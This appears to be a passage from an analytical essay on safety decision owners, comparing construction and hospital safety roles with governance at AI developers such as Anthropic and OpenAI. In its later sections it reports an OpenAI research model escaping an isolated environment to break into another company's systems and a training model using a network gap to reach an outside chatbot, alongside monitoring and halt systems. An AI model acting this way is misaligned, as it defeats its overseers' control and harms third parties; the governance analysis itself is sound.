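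Construction injuries kept falling after principal designers were introduced. Wustemann (2026), in *CDM 2015*, reports that the rate of self-reported construction injuries fell from 3,080 per 100,000 workers in 2015 to 2,500 in 2025, with no similar fall in the economy as a whole. The comparison with the whole economy is more informative than the construction trend alone, but Wustemann considers it debatable how much the rules contributed. Deaths also fell under the roles that principal designers replaced, which makes it harder to credit principal designers with the fall in injuries.

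Enforcement has fallen mostly on contractors rather than designers. Of the 191 convictions under the 2015 rules as of 2023, 37 percent involved the duties of the principal contractor, who runs the site, and 25 percent involved those of other contractors. It is easier for an inspector to see an unsafe trench than to prove that a designer should have avoided the need for the trench.

### Safety training and the difficulty of counting injuries

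Training has the same measurement problem. In the survey of safety programs that Kalev and Dobbin cite, more programs changed behavior than reduced injuries. Some courses may teach habits that don't prevent many accidents. But injuries are also much harder to study than behavior, because most workers aren't injured in any given year.

Suppose a course really does prevent a fifth of injuries, and lowers the yearly rate from 2.5 to 2.0 per 100 workers. The standard formula for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent level gives:

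workers needed in each group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.025 + 0.020) / (0.025 − 0.020)² ≈ 14,100

A course that raised the share of workers wearing a safety harness from 50 to 60 percent, also a change of one-fifth, would need far fewer:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 380

A company with 1,000 workers could therefore run a good study of harness use and learn almost nothing about injuries. If such a study finds more harness use but no fall in injuries, the course may still have worked.

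The same calculation applies to safety officers. A single construction company can't tell from a year or two of accident figures whether appointing one was worthwhile, even if the effect is quite large. SENIC needed data from hundreds of hospitals and hundreds of thousands of patients to test whether infection control programs worked.

### Sustainability officers and regulation

Large polluters in the United States must report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, so researchers can check whether companies pollute less when an executive is responsible for the environment. *Do Chief Sustainability Officers Make Companies Greener?* (Kanashiro and Rivera Cayupi, 2019) studied S&P 500 companies that had to file these reports between 2006 and 2011. Having a chief sustainability officer was associated with higher emissions, although the researchers had expected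 lower ones.

The result depended on regulation. Having an officer was associated with better environmental performance where companies faced strict environmental rules. Kanashiro and Rivera Cayupi argue that enforcement makes companies monitor their emissions and answer for them. Under strict rules, an officer can warn a plant manager that the company will be in trouble if emissions don't fall, instead of having to rely on persuasion.

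Companies may appoint a sustainability officer because their pollution is getting worse or attracting attention, which would make officers look harmful. To reduce this problem, the researchers used propensity score matching, which compares companies that have an officer with companies that don't but seemed about as likely to appoint one. But this method can match companies only on factors the researchers measured, which probably didn't include whether a scandal was approaching.

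The emissions figures are also hard to interpret because companies report their own. A new officer who finds unrecorded leaks will raise the reported total without adding any pollution. Strict regulators may already have forced companies to measure carefully, leaving a new officer fewer unrecorded leaks to find. This could explain part of the difference in results between weak and strict regulation. SENIC avoided a similar problem by doing its own counting.

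Other evidence is more favorable to the officers. One estimate, based on American factories between 2000 and 2020, is that toxic releases fell by about 20 percent after the company appointed a chief sustainability officer, most noticeably in underserved communities. That estimate covers two decades, which gives officers more time to have an effect. Boston College's *Chief sustainability officers may help companies operate more responsibly* also summarizes research linking these officers to more socially responsible activities and fewer irresponsible ones. The average effect of a sustainability officer is therefore uncertain, and the finding about regulation needs a second test.

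Australia's competition regulator has encouraged companies to set up whole compliance systems since 1991, and has sometimes forced them to. Parker and Nielsen's *An Empirical Study of the Implementation of Trade Practices Compliance Systems* surveyed 999 of the country's largest businesses about how far they had done so. Such a survey can show which businesses have a compliance system, but a business could have every recommended part of one and still break the law as often as before.

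### Authority, time, data and enforcement

The table compares the roles on four features that might explain why some did better than others.

| Role | Power over the decision | Time | Data on results | Outside enforcement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital infection-control staff | No control of operations | One nurse per 250 beds | Infection rates, which surgeons saw | Accreditation rule only from 1976 | 32% fewer infections with the full program |
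| Construction coordinator | Advice to the client | Often late, with few resources | Mostly safety documents | Legal duty to appoint one | HSE found little added value |
| Principal designer | Control of design in law, often not in practice | 27% appointed after concept design | Mostly safety documents | Prosecutions, mainly over contractors' duties | Mixed reports, no measured effect on injuries |
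| Chief sustainability officer | Not measured | Not measured | Yearly emissions reports | Weak in some places, strict in others | Better under strict rules, disputed overall |

Formal authority doesn't fully explain why some programs succeed. Infection-control nurses had less power over an operation than a principal designer is supposed to have over a building, yet the hospital programs have the strongest evidence of success. Outside enforcement wasn't necessary either, since most of the improvements SENIC measured came before accreditors required a program.

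Good data seems to matter more than either. Hospitals could see whether infections were falling, and surgeons learned the rates in time to do better in the next operation. A construction project rarely has enough accidents to show whether its coordinator was effective, so clients and inspectors had to judge the coordinator by the documents. Meyer and Rowan expected organizations to rely on ceremony where results are hard to evaluate, and Jefferson's formulaic safety plans fit that expectation.

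Authority probably becomes more important when there are no such data. A nurse with infection rates can persuade a surgeon, but a coordinator who only suspects that a roof will be dangerous needs the power to change the design. A comparison of four roles that differ in so many ways can't prove this. It would help to know whether projects have fewer accidents when the principal designer actually controls the design.

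### When a rule or barrier works better

Sometimes an organization can replace a judgment with a specific requirement, so that nobody has to be made responsible for the judgment. The British construction rules also contain technical requirements for sites, such as supporting the sides of an excavation where it might collapse. When HSE proposed abolishing the coordinator in 2014, it left these requirements almost unchanged because they had "stood the test of time". Some of the physical safeguards date back to regulations from the 1960s.

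Over about 20 years, HSE replaced the coordinating role twice and saw no need to replace the physical safeguards, though it was deciding which rules to rewrite and did not measure how many injuries each one had prevented. A measured example from outside safety is the company that closed the gap between men's and women's bonuses by paying the bonuses automatically.

The 2007 regulations also required companies to check that the people and firms they hired were competent, but HSE dropped the detailed requirement in 2015. Commercial assessment schemes had multiplied, each with its own forms, and small contractors had to prove the same things repeatedly. HSE concluded that the process had distracted companies from whether those they hired were actually competent.

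Excavation rules are much harder to cheat on than competence rules because an inspector can check physical conditions, such as whether a trench is supported. Competence is hard to observe, so companies collect certificates as evidence of it. The job tests in Dobbin and colleagues' study had a similar weakness, since managers could score them dishonestly or ignore them.

Barriers work best against dangers that people already understand and that look much the same each time. The general principles behind British safety law put removing a danger ahead of managing it. For example, a designer protects workers better by moving equipment from the roof to the ground than by specifying a harness. But somebody has to notice the danger while the design can still change, and a rule written for trenches won't help with a new kind of hazard.

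## Who is responsible for safety decisions at AI developers?

Advanced AI models are a much newer hazard than an unsupported trench, and their developers have few tested barriers to rely on. At a minimum, somebody has to judge whether each model is safe enough to keep training, to let employees use, and to release to the public. A safety decision owner is the person or body whose approval a developer needs before it takes one of these steps.

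Letting employees use a model gives it new kinds of access. OpenAI published an account of its safeguards in November 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on that account, a model in internal use can reach the internet, employees' Slack messages, and OpenAI's source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. A company that reviewed its models only before public release would miss this change.

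### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) in the first version of its safety framework, in September 2023. The officer's main duties were to make sure Anthropic carried out the policy and to report every quarter to the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, noting any failures. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its Board.

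The policy was fairly strict at that point. It required a set of safeguards for each level of model capability, and Anthropic committed to pausing development if it couldn't put them in place in time, as GovAI describes. An officer could do much of the job by comparing Anthropic's safeguards with the required ones.

Starting with version 2.0 in October 2024, the RSO had to approve decisions to train or deploy models, review major contracts, handle reports that Anthropic was breaking the policy, and decide how to interpret the policy. Anthropic described the officer as responsible for "reducing catastrophic risk", mainly by making sure the policy was well designed and well carried out. In the same update, Anthropic (2026) admitted some small lapses, such as finishing a round of tests three days late, and concluded that it needed to track its compliance better.

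The last reported change of officer came that month. According to the website AI Productivity, co-founder and chief science officer Jared Kaplan took over from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, who stayed on as chief technology officer. Both held the post alongside a senior technical job, unlike Weber's official or the full-time diversity staff in the 2006 study. Anthropic was advertising for a Head of Responsible Scaling at the time, so the officer probably doesn't do most of the daily work.

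Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on July 8, 2026. In it, Anthropic lists six duties for the RSO:

1. proposing changes to the policy when needed
2. approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on Anthropic's risk assessments
3. reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy
4. overseeing how Anthropic carries out the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources
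5. receiving and dealing with reports that Anthropic may be breaking the policy
6. making judgment calls about what the policy means and how it applies

On paper, the RSO has more authority than almost any officer in the earlier studies. The diversity manager at the Massachusetts electronics company could only question a promotion, while here the decision requires the RSO's approval. The RSO's duty to review contracts also matters, because a sales team might otherwise promise a partner a model before anyone had finished assessing it.

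Unlike the 2024 version, the current description makes the officer responsible for "the implementation of this policy" and doesn't mention reducing catastrophic risk. If the policy turned out to allow something dangerous, the older description would have given the officer a clear reason to object, but under the newer one the officer could say the job was done. The duty to propose changes partly addresses this, but an officer can propose a change without being answerable for the result.

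The 2024 version also gave the officer a seventh duty, to notify the Board promptly of any violation that posed a material risk. Anthropic still promises to tell the Board, but as a company rather than through the officer. That makes sense if the violation might be the officer's own, but it also means that no particular person is assigned the job.

### Fewer fixed rules, more judgment

The policy now leaves more to the officer's judgment than it did in 2023. In the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic stopped listing the specific safeguards that future models would need because it had come to see such a list as too rigid. It now asks whether a developer can make a strong argument that its models are safe. It also stopped promising to keep risk below a fixed level whatever its competitors do, arguing that a careful company that pauses alone may leave AI development to careless ones.

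A checklist gives the officer an answer that others can verify, but whether an argument is strong enough is a matter of opinion, and the people with the authority to approve it decide. Shortly before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

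That threshold is a good example of how much can depend on interpretation. Version 3.0 of the policy referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace of AI progress as a whole, or doubling the productivity of researchers. To see the difference, take the illustrative figures Anthropic now uses, in which a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times as much algorithmic efficiency:

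normal year: 3 × 3 = 9 times

double the pace of progress: 9 × 9 = 81 times

Now suppose AI doubles researchers' productivity, that this doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, and that computing power grows as before:

double the pace of algorithms only: 3 × (3 × 3) = 27 times

A model that did this would cross the threshold under the second interpretation but fall well short under the first. Anthropic settled on the first interpretation in version 3.1.

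By July, another question had come up about whether the threshold would be crossed if AI greatly sped up research while other things slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed level. Anthropic decided that this would not count as crossing it either, because the trend might continue. Both answers are defensible, and Anthropic published both as formal revisions. But the RSO can settle smaller questions of this kind alone, under the sixth duty.

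The threshold may already have been triggered. The Financial Times reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news summary. The critics mentioned in the summary objected to a race toward AI that can build itself, which suggests, but doesn't establish, that the activated part concerned automated research.

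### What the chief executive, Board and Trust decide

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models and whether their benefits justify their risks. The company's experts write a draft and collect criticism from colleagues, and usually from trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the RSO then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or deploy models.

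When the chief executive and the safety officer must both approve a report, the chief executive can't easily claim that the decision was someone else's, as the dictators in the Zurich experiment could.

The policy seems to require both to agree, which would let the RSO block a model. But it has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them, and no rule about who appoints or removes the RSO. The RSO's veto would be weaker if the chief executive could replace the officer than if only the Board could.

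Once the chief executive and the RSO approve a report, they promptly send it to the Board and the Trust, along with their decisions and the internal feedback. The Board and the Trust ordinarily don't vote on those decisions. The 2024 policy was stricter about timing, requiring Anthropic to tell them of a decision to go ahead before acting on it.

The Board and the Trust do get a vote in one important case. Anthropic might argue that a model is acceptable because competitors' models already pose similar risks, so its own adds little. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both bodies must explicitly approve the report. The extra check is sensible because a company under commercial pressure would find this argument the most tempting.

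However, the policy does not specifically assign anyone to decide whether the argument played a "major role". Because the RSO's duties include interpreting the policy, the RSO may help decide whether the Board gets a vote on the RSO's own conclusion.

Risk Reports also don't coincide with releases. If Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has analyzed publicly, it must publish a separate analysis. For a model that only its employees use, it has 30 days to do so after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The next Risk Report must then explain how Anthropic made the decision and whether it still looks reasonable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also describes a review that takes place before internal deployment.

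### Who checks Anthropic's decisions?

Anthropic must get an outside review of a report if it covers models that have crossed the automated research threshold and its public version leaves out information readers need to judge its conclusions. The RSO, the chief executive, the Board or the Trust can each decide that too much is missing, so the RSO can't prevent a review by insisting the public version is complete. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review of any report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers.

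Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. They receive the report within a week of the Board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Their comments could therefore appear more than a month after the chief executive and the RSO decide.

Research on accountability suggests this is late, because the two of them will already have a choice to defend. A reviewer known to be tough could still influence the draft, because its writers would anticipate the criticism. Anthropic says it is working toward reviews that finish before the Board and the Trust consider a report, and may require this later.

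At least 200 Anthropic employees receive each report unredacted. Until July 2026, everyone with regular clearance received the unredacted version, but they now get one with minimal redactions. Anthropic says it made the change because some information is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. Many people can still read the full report and could criticize it, though whether they speak up depends on what happens to those who do.

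The August report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, of one of the report's risk assessments. Such a review might catch errors that tired employees miss. But it isn't independent, because the assessment has to establish, among other things, whether Claude models can be trusted.

Employees who think Anthropic is breaking the policy can report it anonymously. They can choose among several recipients, including the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO's conduct, at least one of the recipients must be a member of the Board. The Board also gets a quarterly summary of all reports, whether or not Anthropic found them justified. These safeguards partly make up for the fact that the RSO helps write the policy, interprets it, applies it and hears complaints about it.

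The chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy, and the Board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences from the previous one.

About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed the main procedures in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The firm does not assess whether the decisions were good. For example, it could find that the Responsible Scaling Officer never approved a Risk Report, but it could not detect that a model was dangerous if everyone had approved it by the correct procedure.

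### OpenAI's advisory group and chief executive

OpenAI has no direct equivalent of the RSO. Under the April 2025 version of its main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence about a model and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

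The safety committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has some legal backing. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee can require safety measures, up to and including stopping a release.

Anthropic's strongest check is its RSO, who takes part in the decision, while its Board usually only receives the result. OpenAI's strongest check is a board committee that can stop a release, since the advisers inside the company can be overruled. The RSO is likely to know more about a model than the committee does, and to know it sooner. The committee is further from the chief executive's control, but it depends on employees to tell it when something is wrong.

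OpenAI's arrangement may be changing. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to severe risks. By August it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### Responsibility assigned to a company

OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for meeting its legal obligations. It covers risks such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident, and it has a section titled "Allocation of responsibility for risk management".

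The section assigns responsibility to companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the European Union's code of practice. The Irish company's board of directors oversees the risks for European purposes. The section refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on deployment.

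A regulator can fine a legal entity, but an engineer who finds a problem on a Friday evening needs to know which person to call. It also takes a person to ask a colleague why a test was skipped.

The wording on approvals also omits who decides. A model "may be approved" for further development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI does promise to record why it considers the risk acceptable, taking into account the advisory group's recommendations, and what could invalidate that reasoning. This record could help someone later reconstruct the decision.

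Seven people or groups can propose changes to this framework, including the Safety Advisory Group, the Head of Preparedness, the chief information security officer and the general counsel. The legal department runs the process and decides which updates are required. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight", a weaker term than the approval that Anthropic's Board must give. Several people can therefore put forward a good idea, but no single person is at fault if an outdated rule stays in place.

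A job title in a document also doesn't show how much of a team supports the person who holds it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Stage reviews and halt orders

OpenAI has since added more checkpoints. It tightened its requirements after one of its research models escaped an isolated environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's November account of its safeguards, divides a model's development and use into research, internal deployment and external deployment.

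At OpenAI, a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it can move to the next stage, 日本時事新聞 reports. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them. Because the advisory group's review is optional, it is easiest to leave out when a project is late.

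The advisory group does have the final word on one question, which is whether to make a safety incident public when people disagree about it. Any OpenAI employee can propose disclosure. This gives the group authority over what the public learns about a failure, but not over whether to run the risk in the first place.

OpenAI also built a central system, called the Control Room, that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if the researcher who wrote the program didn't include a way to stop it. The delay comes from stored permission checks, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. If the Control Room fails, the output of OpenAI's most advanced research models stops.

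This is a barrier of the kind that worked well in construction, but someone still has to give the order in many cases. In September 2026, a model in training used a gap in its network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring noticed within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it 3 minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. Compared with that, the new system's delay is tiny:

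35 seconds / 9,000 seconds = 0.4 percent

Most of the time went into noticing the problem, understanding it and deciding what to do. A faster switch saves very little time if the person on duty isn't sure they are allowed to use it. OpenAI's systems now stop a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, so no one has to make that decision in the clearest cases.

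Training decisions are also starting to require more evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before the company continues any advanced reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI eventually aspires to produce a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. It is still writing the framework for this.

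OpenAI has begun bringing outside assessors into the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organizations that will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangement has procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. Assessors who work on site and talk to employees may learn things that a reviewer with only a finished report would not.

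The table compares the main decisions at the two companies. The OpenAI row combines the 2025 Preparedness Framework, the 2025 agreements, and the practices OpenAI described in November 2026.

| Decision | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary Risk Report | Internal experts | Chief executive and RSO | No specific power in the policy; the Board keeps its general authority | Board and Trust after approval; outside reviewers in some cases |
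| Anthropic, when the case relies heavily on competitors' risks | Internal experts | Chief executive and RSO, with approval from the Board and the Trust | The Board or the Trust, by refusing approval | Outside reviewers in some cases |
| OpenAI, release of a model | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | The board; its safety committee can stop a release | Safety committee; embedded assessors |

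### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other developers have published less about who makes safety decisions. The 2025 frameworks of three of them show some of the range, though they may be out of date because safety frameworks change often. Anthropic issued five versions of its own between February and July 2026.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, relied on committees under its safety framework. When a model came close to a dangerous capability, the plan for dealing with it went to corporate bodies "such as" the laboratory's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, or a compliance council at Google. The AGI Safety Council also reviewed how well the framework was working. All three are identifiable groups of senior people, but the framework didn't specify which of them made the final decision.

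Meta gave the decision to a leadership team, whose members it did not name. The team could approve a model, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. This is close to how companies ordinarily make large decisions.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, planned to assign an owner to each major risk, such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. Of the three, this comes closest to making a named person answerable. It might also help people notice a danger that a general safety officer would overlook. But an owner who is responsible for reducing a risk isn't necessarily someone whose approval the company needs before a release, and with three owners it is possible for each to be satisfied while the model as a whole is not safe.

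### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, which it calls systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

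The code has a commitment on allocating responsibility, and it is the most detailed of the legal texts on this subject. Signatories must define who does what at every level of the organization. The commitment separates four jobs:

- Oversight means supervising how the company manages the risks. It should go to a board committee or another suitable independent body.
- Ownership means managing the risks themselves, including the response to serious incidents. It should go to executives who run the activities that create the risks, such as research and product development, and who then assign parts of it to managers below them.
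- Support and monitoring means helping the owners and checking on them. It should go to at least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development.
- Assurance means giving the board, or a similar body, an independent opinion on whether the whole system is adequate. It should go to someone like a head of internal audit, with outside assessors where appropriate.

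A company that follows this pattern is presumed to meet the commitment, but other companies can try to show that their arrangements work equally well. The code therefore comes close to requiring a named senior person. It also asks companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

Separating responsibility for risks from the job of monitoring them guards against organizational licensing, because the executive who runs research is still responsible for its risks. Someone else, who gains less from a fast release, checks how the executive handles them.

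Anthropic's RSO doesn't match any single role in this scheme, because the officer both approves decisions, which is close to ownership, and oversees compliance, which is close to monitoring. If Kaplan still holds the post while serving as chief science officer, he would be hard to count as the independent executive the code describes. Anthropic may still comply with the code, since it uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its own policy, and may have given the monitoring job to someone else.

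OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is the public summary of a fuller document for the European code, and the full version may assign these responsibilities to particular executives. But employees and outsiders who have only the summary can't hold those executives accountable for them.

### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. Among other things, the framework must describe the company's "internal governance practices" for making sure it carries out the framework, and how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company.

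The law does not require the company to name a responsible person. A developer could comply by describing a committee, a chain of approvals or, as OpenAI does in its public framework, a legal entity with internal governance structures. The company is liable for penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

California bars retaliation against employees who report serious dangers, if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report inside the company, and must share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Executives who receive a report will find it harder to say later that nobody told them, though the law doesn't make any one of them responsible for acting on it.

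New York came closer to requiring a named person. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have made developers designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that replaced much of the text with language modeled on California's law, and the requirement does not appear to have survived. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them 72 hours rather than 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

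Neither state has anything like Britain's Senior Managers Regime for banks. A regulator investigating an accident would have to use the company's framework and records to work out who approved the model.

Illinois took a different approach with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor can ask who approved a model and what evidence they had. But if auditors check only whether a developer followed its own framework, a company can easily pass without ever having made a specific person responsible for approving models.

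## How should a safety officer's role at an AI developer be designed?

Laws and company policies describe what a safety officer is supposed to do, but it is harder to learn what happens in practice. These roles are only a few years old, and most of the information about them comes from the developers themselves.

### What Anthropic found when it checked itself

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and listed four lapses. One was the round of tests that finished three days late. In the same round, researchers replaced the policy's tasks for testing how well a model works on its own but didn't update the policy. Some tests also left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. Finally, the tests in one area weren't designed to establish the safety margin mentioned in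 the policy.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The weak tests matter more than the late ones, though the late ones are the easiest lapse to spot. A test that ends three days late will usually give the same result, but one that doesn't draw out a model's full ability could let a dangerous model pass.

Anthropic then relaxed some of the rules, for example by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the shorter interval had forced teams to test more often but less thoroughly. But when a company misses a rule and then rewrites it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the new rule is better or just more convenient for the company.

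Anthropic disclosed a much larger failure in August 2026. For eleven months, the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access and had some 133 million exchanges with the models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging, so nobody reviewed the traffic.

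Anthropic later had a Claude model search the transcripts, and the model marked 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from planned exercises in which testers try to provoke bad behavior. Employees read the remaining 62, along with 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The search would have missed any danger the model failed to detect, but the result is fairly reassuring.

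In February, Anthropic had rated the risk from its models as very low without considering these platforms, a rating it has since corrected to low. Its policy requires the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) to approve such reports, so two people who could stop a release presumably approved this report while the filters were off. An officer's power to withhold approval helps only if someone has found the gap.

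Employees might find such gaps first. According to Anthropic (2026), its employees have an emergency system for possible harmful uses of its services, a general forum for safety concerns, and an anonymous channel for reporting violations of the policy. Since February 2026 they have also been able to ask informally whether something might be a violation, which should help people who aren't sure enough to accuse anyone. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the number of reports it receives or any results from the yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures.

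### What an outside reviewer noticed

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its Claude Opus 4.6 model automating research. METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed this reasoning in detail in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). According to the review, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because the model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests.

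METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey covered only 16 people, its answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer, 6 percent of the total, as a "no". METR added that the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it automated all of it.

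METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. With only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. An executive with a launch date has little reason to check whether a correct conclusion was also well argued, but this matters because the same argument might support a wrong conclusion about the next model.

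Based on its review, METR expected corrections to the report, but it published the review in May, too late to affect the release because the model was already public.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers also depend on employees who will talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but did not specify what the three had done.

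The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate its models' break-in at Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI systems. The researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

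They addressed the letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in. They also feared that OpenAI's communication about the firings would discourage others from disagreeing openly about safety. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) describes the case as a dispute over how staff can work with outside evaluators.

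The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a rule about sharing information while doing the job the company assigned. A developer with valuable and dangerous technology needs such rules. But if managers decide afterward which conversations with a reviewer were acceptable, other employees will probably tell reviewers less, even if these firings were justified.

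A developer could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing, before a review starts, what employees may share. It could also require approval from its board's safety committee before dismissing anyone who works with outside reviewers. To limit the risk of protecting a real leaker, the company could suspend that person's access while the committee decides.

### Ethics staff at technology companies

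Technology companies had employees responsible for ethics before they had AI safety officers. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, call these employees "ethics owners". They work in companies where people tend to look for technical fixes, let the market decide what is possible and trust talented engineers to solve problems. These companies risk reducing ethics to whatever fits those assumptions, such as a checklist or a software tool.

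In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) describe three obstacles such employees faced. Product launches took priority over their work, ethics was hard to express in the metrics their companies rewarded, and frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships they relied on. Those who raised problems also took on considerable personal risk, especially if they came from marginalized backgrounds.

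Interviews can't show how common these problems are, and frustrated employees may be more willing to talk. But the obstacles closely resemble those that made British construction coordinators ineffective. The launch date is the hardest to overcome, because it forces a decision even if the safety work isn't finished.

### A release in three days

Suppose it is Tuesday and a developer plans to release a model on Friday. A test of whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon won't finish until the following Monday. The model has answered 250 of the 500 questions without giving any dangerous answers, and a competitor released a new model last week.

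The half-finished test is weaker evidence than it looks. If the model would give a dangerous answer to 1 question in 200, the chance of seeing no dangerous answers is:

after 250 questions: 0.995²⁵⁰ = 0.29

after 500 questions: 0.995⁵⁰⁰ = 0.08

Waiting until Monday would therefore cut the chance of missing the problem from 29 to 8 percent.

In the first case, the company has only a rule requiring it to finish all dangerous-capability tests before a release. If everyone follows the rule, the release moves to Monday or later. But somebody has to decide what "finish" means. The launch team might call 250 questions a complete test, or decide that the model is too similar to the last one to need one. People can make such decisions in good faith. Anthropic's researchers believed in 2024 that their substitute tasks were better than the ones in the policy, and they may have been right. The team could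 also keep the release date by rushing the remaining questions, which would satisfy the rule but make the test worse.

With training alone, several engineers know that 250 clean answers don't mean much. Without that knowledge, nobody would raise the problem. But each engineer may assume that the testing team would have objected if the release were unsafe, while the testing team assumes that the launch manager has read its update. Nobody has the job of stopping the release, so it goes ahead on Friday unless someone volunteers to argue with the launch manager.

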